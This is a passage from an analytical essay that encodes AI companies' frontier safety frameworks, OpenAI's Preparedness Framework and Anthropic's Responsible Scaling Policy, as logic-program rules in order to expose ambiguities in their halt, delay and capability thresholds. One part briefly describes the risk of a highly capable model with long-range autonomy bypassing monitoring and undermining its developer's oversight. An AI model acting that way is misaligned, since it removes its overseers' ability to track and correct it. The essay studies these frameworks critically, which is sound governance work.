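| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
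| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The same model made all the judgements, so the result doesn't show that different models, or people, would agree as much. Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions, but He and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule still matches its author's intent.

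The first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. This makes agreement easier, since most conversations never mention torture and a reply on another subject plainly doesn't condone it. But it also changes some verdicts, because a reply that describes torture without condemning or condoning it violates the original principle and satisfies the revised one.

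## Company safety frameworks read as conditional rules

A frontier safety framework rests on a few conditional commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, the company will apply safeguard Y". GovAI, a research organisation, traces this form in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic first published in 2023. Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

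The syntax of a rule like "if X, the company must do Y" looks easy to encode, since ":-" means "if" in logic programming. X is harder to establish because it describes what a model could do, which a company learns slowly, from tests and expert opinion. Readers therefore disagree mostly about what the company must do while it is still unsure whether X is true.

### OpenAI's duty to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas, including cybersecurity. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards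 and security standards that would be adequate for a model at that level.

OpenAI publishes the framework as prose and tables, with no formal version of the rules, and Anthropic does the same with its policy. The following encoding of the duty to halt is only an illustration:

```
critical(M) :- zero_days(M).
critical(M) :- novel_attacks(M).
must_halt(M) :- critical(M), not standard_specified.
breach(M) :- must_halt(M), developing(M).
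```

Each atom mixes questions that a test or record can answer with questions that need judgement:

| Atom | A test or record can settle | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| `zero_days(M)` | Whether the exploits work and whether a person helped | How many systems are "many", and which are "hardened" and "critical" |
| `novel_attacks(M)` | Whether the attack succeeded and what instructions the model received | Whether the strategy was "novel" |
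| `standard_specified` | Whether OpenAI has written a standard | Whether the standard is adequate for a Critical model |
| `developing(M)` | Whether OpenAI trained the model further | Whether safety testing counts as development |

Read literally, the word "specified" ends the halt as soon as OpenAI has written the standard down, even if it has not built the safeguards. Other passages of the framework close this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is under development. An encoder who worked only from the table of thresholds would miss this and leave out a rule:

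```
breach(M) :- critical(M), developing(M), not safeguards_suffice(M).
```

A reader might miss an exception in OpenAI's framework. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. The exception covers "the level of safeguards", and OpenAI does not specify whether that includes the duty to halt.

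### "Cannot rule out" and "reached"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI stated that Astra had reached it.

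The encoding above requires a halt once a model has reached the level. A more cautious drafter could require one unless OpenAI has ruled the level out, using strong negation:

```
must_halt(M) :- model(M), not -critical(M), not standard_specified.
-critical(M) :- -zero_days(M), -novel_attacks(M).
```

The last line is needed because either ability is enough to reach the level, so OpenAI has to exclude both. If OpenAI has not yet specified a standard, the two versions give these verdicts:

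| OpenAI's finding | Halt if "reached" | Halt if "not ruled out" |
|---|---|---|
| A model is High and not Critical | no halt | no halt |
| Astra on August 7: cannot rule out Critical | no halt | halt |
| Astra on September 1: Critical | halt | halt |

The verdicts differ for the 25 days between the two announcements. During that time OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. It presented these steps as making "further development of this model" safe, so it did not regard development as having stopped. Under the cautious rule, not stopping development was a breach.

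The framework itself ties the halt to "reached". Weaker evidence triggers weaker duties:

| Condition in the framework | Duty |
|---|---|
| A system "appears likely to cross" a threshold | Start work on safeguards |
| A model is "forecasted to reach" Critical | Apply additional safeguards during development |
| A model reaches Critical | Halt until a standard exists, and apply sufficient safeguards during development |

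On this point the text supports OpenAI, whose response in August resembles the duty that a forecast triggers. But "cannot rule out" is not one of the conditions that trigger a duty. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is Critical cannot rule it out, but is unlikely to forecast it. On a strict reading of the text, the August 7 announcement triggered none of the three duties, and OpenAI did more than was required.

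OpenAI's earlier conduct might have led a reader to expect a halt. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. The press also blurred the difference between possibly reaching Critical and actually reaching it. On August 19, OpenAI had said only "may meet", but the headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described models as reaching the level.

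"Reached" can refer either to what the model is able to do or to a finding by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the leaders who review the evidence and recommend safeguards. Suppose Astra already had the relevant abilities on August 7 and OpenAI needed until September 1 to confirm them. The duty to halt would have begun in August under the first reading and in September under the second. The second reading is much easier to audit because a finding leaves a dated record, but a company could postpone its duty by postponing the finding.

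From September 1, the verdict depended on whether OpenAI had specified a standard for the Critical level. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An auditor would therefore need the date of the new standard as well as the date of the finding.

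### A condition in the next column

The 2025 text also shows where the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex came from. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. In the row for High cyber capability, the risk column describes how a model with this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy might bypass monitoring and undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment but does not mention autonomy.

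A reader who takes the safeguards column by itself gets the first rule below, and one who carries the condition across from the risk column gets the second:

```
need_safeguards(M) :- high_cyber(M), large_internal(M).
need_safeguards(M) :- high_cyber(M), autonomy(M), large_internal(M).
```

The safeguards column favours the Midas Project's reading, because a reader would expect a condition on a duty to appear next to the duty. OpenAI can answer that the safeguards exist to address the risk described in the same row. The table's layout does not settle whether the risk description explains the duty or limits it.

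The same problem occurs in the framework's separate table of capabilities that OpenAI is still researching. The row for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area, but does not specify whether the model must also have long-range autonomy. In both cases, an encoder has to decide which conditions apply, because a logic program must state them explicitly.

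### Helping experts or replacing them

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". It still judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2.

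That judgement depends on the word "substitute". A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, not if it only makes experts faster. With a CB-2 model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist.

The wording was new. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February, set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help threat actors", with moderately resourced teams backed by experts as an example. Anthropic replaced this on May 26, and in its history of the policy Anthropic (2026) gives the reason that the new threshold better tracks "the threat model of concern". The two versions can be encoded as alternatives:

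```
cb2(M) :- helps_significantly(M), far_beyond_covid(M).
cb2(M) :- substitutes(M), covid_scale(M).
```

Neither version is stricter in every case. The February wording requires less help from the model, but the weapon must threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also counts weapons whose consequences would be comparable to the pandemic's. Mythos 5 appears to meet the February condition on help, so under that wording the verdict would have depended on how much damage the weapon could do. The timing means that an auditor has to establish which version applied, but it does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold because of Mythos 5.

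Readers who agree on "substitute" can still disagree about how much expertise the model must replace. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 may be able to substitute for world-class experts "in a few areas", though not for most forms of such expertise. If one area is enough, the encoding is

`cb2(M) :- model(M), specialism(S), substitutes(M,S).`

If the model has to cover every specialism that the project needs, it is

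`gap(M) :- model(M), specialism(S), not substitutes(M,S).`
`cb2(M) :- model(M), not gap(M).`

Anthropic's definition refers to "end-to-end" design and deployment, which favours the requirement to cover everything. On that reading its verdict is easy to defend.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise about crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered fungus. Three pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the other three pairs beat all the specialists' pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, the exercise had only six pairs and no group that worked without the model, so it can only compare generalists with specialists.

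Against this, Anthropic weighed the model's weak record at producing new ideas and its tendency to carry out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also listed its own inability to test whether the model's biological designs would work. The encoding that requires every specialism treats missing evidence the same way. It uses default negation, so a specialism that nobody has tested counts as a gap and keeps the model below the threshold.

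For CB-1, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, so it treated Mythos 5 as having passed. The same system card therefore applies a "not ruled out" test to known weapons (CB-1) and something closer to a "reached" test to novel ones (CB-2). There may be good reasons for this difference, but it does not appear in the definitions of the two thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was closer to a single cautious standard, under which a model could keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Mythos 5 would have failed such a test, because Anthropic placed it "near the border" of CB-2.

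The verdict had fewer consequences than one might expect. Crossing CB-2 commits Anthropic to extend its existing level of protection to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and send recommendations to policymakers. Anthropic had already restricted frontier biology research in Claude Fable 5, the version for general release. The policy recommends a more demanding standard, security against well-resourced thieves, for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2.

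### When Anthropic must delay

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the 2023 commitment to pause with duties that depend on competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In outline:

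```
delay :- highly_capable, clear_lead, not contained.
delay :- highly_capable, rivals_safe, not matches_rivals.
```

The table compares these rules with the 2023 commitment as GovAI summarises it. In every row, Anthropic has a highly capable model and lacks adequate safeguards.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | pause | delay |
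| Some are close, and all have stronger safeguards | pause | delay |
| Some are close, and one is careless | pause | no duty |
| Too little to tell | pause | no duty |

A single careless competitor close behind removes both duties. Anthropic defends this result, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The last row is harder to justify on those grounds. Both duties require positive evidence about other companies, so the prose has the effect of default negation, and Anthropic has neither duty when it lacks that evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that "in many cases" it will lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

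The duty also begins and ends on different conditions. It begins with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The encoding therefore needs times:

```
delay(T) :- highly_capable(T), clear_lead(T), not contained(T).
delay(T+1) :- delay(T), believed_lead(T+1), not contained(T+1).
```

Suppose Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead in March. In May, a rumour about a competitor weakens the evidence, but Anthropic still believes it is well ahead. It must keep delaying if it finished its model in March, but if it finished the same model in May, the duty to delay never began. An auditor who looked only at the facts in May could not tell whether Anthropic had to delay.

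In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. It regards this as a clarification, since the earlier text did not forbid such pauses. The current version goes further, saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the duties do not cover. As with "should" in the Model Spec, the text does not specify how much weight an encoder should give this phrase.

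People still disagree about what the older commitment was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A reader objects in the discussion that the older text was very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change.

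The two positions are compatible, because the old rule had no exception for competitors and Anthropic had the power to replace it. An encoding of the old policy would have returned "pause" in all four rows until the new version took effect. Formal semantics can settle what a version requires, but it cannot stop a company from adopting another one.

### What a number settles

Numerical thresholds can leave room for interpretation, as words such as "significantly" do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework counted a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so the same model could pass one test and fail the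 other. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the rate of progress.

Even "double the rate" needs a formula. Suppose that computing power and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective scale of AI training by $g$ each year. A doubled rate fits two years of growth into one:

$$g \times g = g^2.$$

In Anthropic's example $g$ is 9, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year. Doubling the yearly factor instead would set the threshold at 18-fold growth.

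In July Anthropic revised the definition again, because readers could still disagree about the baseline. Let $r$ be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Let $b$ be the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and $h$ the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The threshold now requires

$$r \ge 2b \quad \text{and} \quad r \ge 2h.$$

Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady ($h = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $r = 1$). AI has then doubled the rate from what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. Nobody can observe $b$ directly, and Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult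 to operationalize".

A test score is easier to apply, but auditors can still doubt what the test measures. Anthropic considers a model's performance on two long virology tasks notable if it scores above 0.80. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other. The older, weaker Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 on that second task. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that the scoring guide rewards, and does not believe the model became less capable. Two auditors would agree that 0.77 is below 0.80, but neither could conclude from this that Mythos 5 is the safer model. They might also disagree about whether a model has to exceed 0.80 on one task or both.

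OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but its Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence instead of tying the verdict to a score. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. Scores can also change quickly. Axios reported in December that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Neither score is enough to determine whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks, which is how OpenAI defines High.

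An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds this definition vague. It adds that the threshold depends on "automating" attacks, although AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates anything. A numerical capability threshold would not settle how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse work, which the review also finds unclear.

### Why companies leave terms open

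Companies give serious reasons for leaving terms vague. Anthropic used to list specific controls for each future level of capability, but now considers such lists "overly rigid". It prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is contained, whatever form it takes. It also warns that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or raise alarms far below the level that matters. OpenAI likewise describes its example safeguards as illustrative, not a definitive checklist.

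Exact rules can also produce compliance that makes nobody safer. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several cases in which it had missed "the full letter" of its requirements:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The extra days had improved the tests, and Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.
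- It replaced some placeholder tests with ones it considered better, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first.
- It had promised a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the available methods could not measure such a margin with confidence in one area.

An auditor with a formal encoding would have reported a breach of the deadline, and Anthropic would have been right that the breach did little harm. The missed margin is more troubling because nobody could establish whether the company complied, even though the rule was exact. But Anthropic wrote this review itself, and a company has an interest in describing its lapses as harmless.

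Anthropic also acknowledges a drawback of flexibility, which is that one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, but for now the companies mostly decide for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resolves doubts about whether the framework covers a model. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review covers the rules that are easiest to encode, such as publication dates, but not whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-2.

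An auditor may even be unsure which document to encode. OpenAI's official framework under California's law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which only partly overlaps with its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI breaks a promise in the Preparedness Framework, it has therefore not necessarily failed to follow the framework that the law refers to.

Flexibility is much easier to justify for some words than for others. OpenAI has good reason to let experts decide what counts as "novel", because nobody can list every novel attack in advance. But it doesn't guard against unforeseen risks by leaving unclear whether a condition in one column limits a duty in the next, whether "reached" refers to an ability or a finding, or what happens while the company is unsure. A drafter can settle all three and still leave "novel" open.

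OpenAI could add a sentence such as "If we cannot rule out that a model has reached Critical, we will pause its training until the Safety Advisory Group has decided." The main objection is that this rule would discourage candour. Under it, OpenAI's announcement of August 7 would have required the company to pause its own training run, and a company bound by such a rule might avoid writing "cannot rule out" or avoid running the test. The drafter can reduce this incentive by setting a deadline for the tests and treating a missing result as "not ruled out". The company would then gain nothing by leaving the question unanswered, although it could still be tempted to rule the capability out too soon.
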